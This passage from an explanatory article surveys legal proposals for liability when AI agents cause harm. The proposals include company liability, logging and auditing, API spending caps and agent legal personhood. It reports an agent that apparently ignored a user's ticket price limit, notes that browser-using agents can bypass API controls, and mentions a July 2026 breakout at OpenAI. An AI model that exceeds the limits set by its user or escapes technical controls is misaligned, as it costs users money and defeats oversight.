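Kolt is more doubtful than Herbosch, mainly because the usual ways of controlling human agents may fail with software. Employers can motivate people with bonuses, but an AI agent is not necessarily motivated by money. Building in a concern for its own finances could give it interests that conflict with its user's. Bonuses also wouldn't fix the many failures that come from a lack of competence. Monitoring has the problems already described, whether people or other AI agents do it. Fines and prison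 don't deter software, and shutting an agent down may be costly if a business depends on it.

The obvious alternative is to fine the company instead, since it does care about money. A developer facing large claims has good reason to make its agents more reliable. Kolt largely agrees and recommends liability for the companies behind unsafe agents, so he and Herbosch disagree less than it first appears. But Kolt still worries that lawsuits will not work well without better information. He wants systems that identify agents, track them in real time and log their actions, as well as more access for outside auditors. The ticket case supports him, because without a log the user can't tell whether the model ignored the price limit or the travel company's software never passed it on.

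Kolt also warns that copying agency law could make matters worse. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has, so a company might reduce its liability by supervising its AI less. Agency law also holds specialists to a higher standard of care. If courts held a dedicated AI travel agent to a higher standard than a general-purpose one, large developers might avoid building specialised agents and leave them to companies with less money to spend on safety. Courts could avoid the first problem by asking how much control a company should have had. The second is harder to avoid, since it is reasonable to expect more from a product sold for one particular job.

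Desai, a professor of business law at Georgia Tech, and Riedl, a computer scientist there, reject the call to treat software agents like human ones. They use agency law to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for ways to do both in software. Much of their answer relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to send requests to each other. An airline or payment company decides which requests its API will accept. In the ticket case, a payment API with a $600 limit would have blocked the charge, whatever the agent had decided. This is better than a right to sue, because the user never loses the money.

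Desai and Riedl add two other controls. One is value alignment, or training models to avoid harmful behaviour. They find that computer scientists have neglected the duty of loyalty that human agents owe their principals, and they want developers to include it in that training. The other is software that explains an agent's actions so that users can correct or prevent mistakes. They are sceptical of the more alarming predictions, such as an agent ordering a thousand pizzas, but accept that agents may make mistakes faster and at greater cost than people do.

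Interfaces cannot prevent every harm, however. An agent that works through a web browser, clicking and typing as a person would, can bypass an API altogether, and a spending cap won't stop an agent from buying a cheap ticket to the wrong city. Technical barriers can also fail, as in the July 2026 breakout at OpenAI. When they do, someone has to pay for the damage, and good engineering does not determine who. Desai and Riedl's approach can reduce the number of disputes, and Herbosch and Kolt address the ones that remain.

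### Making the agent a legal person

Another proposal is to make the agent itself liable for damages. Legal scholars have debated personhood for AI since at least 1992, when Lawrence Solum published an article on it, and Eliot later wrote a Daily Journal column on the subject. The idea has a precedent in corporations, which are legal persons even though they can't be imprisoned. Kolt cites Matthew Oliver, a philosopher who discusses giving AI programs legal personhood and their own assets to pay damages. A booking agent with its own fund could refund the $1,200 while the companies argued over who was at fault.

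The difficulty is who pays into the fund. If the travel company put in $500 and owed nothing more, the user would be worse off than if the company were liable. Curtis Karnow warned in 1996 that people would be tempted to treat sophisticated agents as separate legal entities because doing so absolves the humans involved. Lawmakers could require enough money or insurance to cover likely claims, but the companies would then be paying for the harm anyway, and making them liable directly would be simpler.
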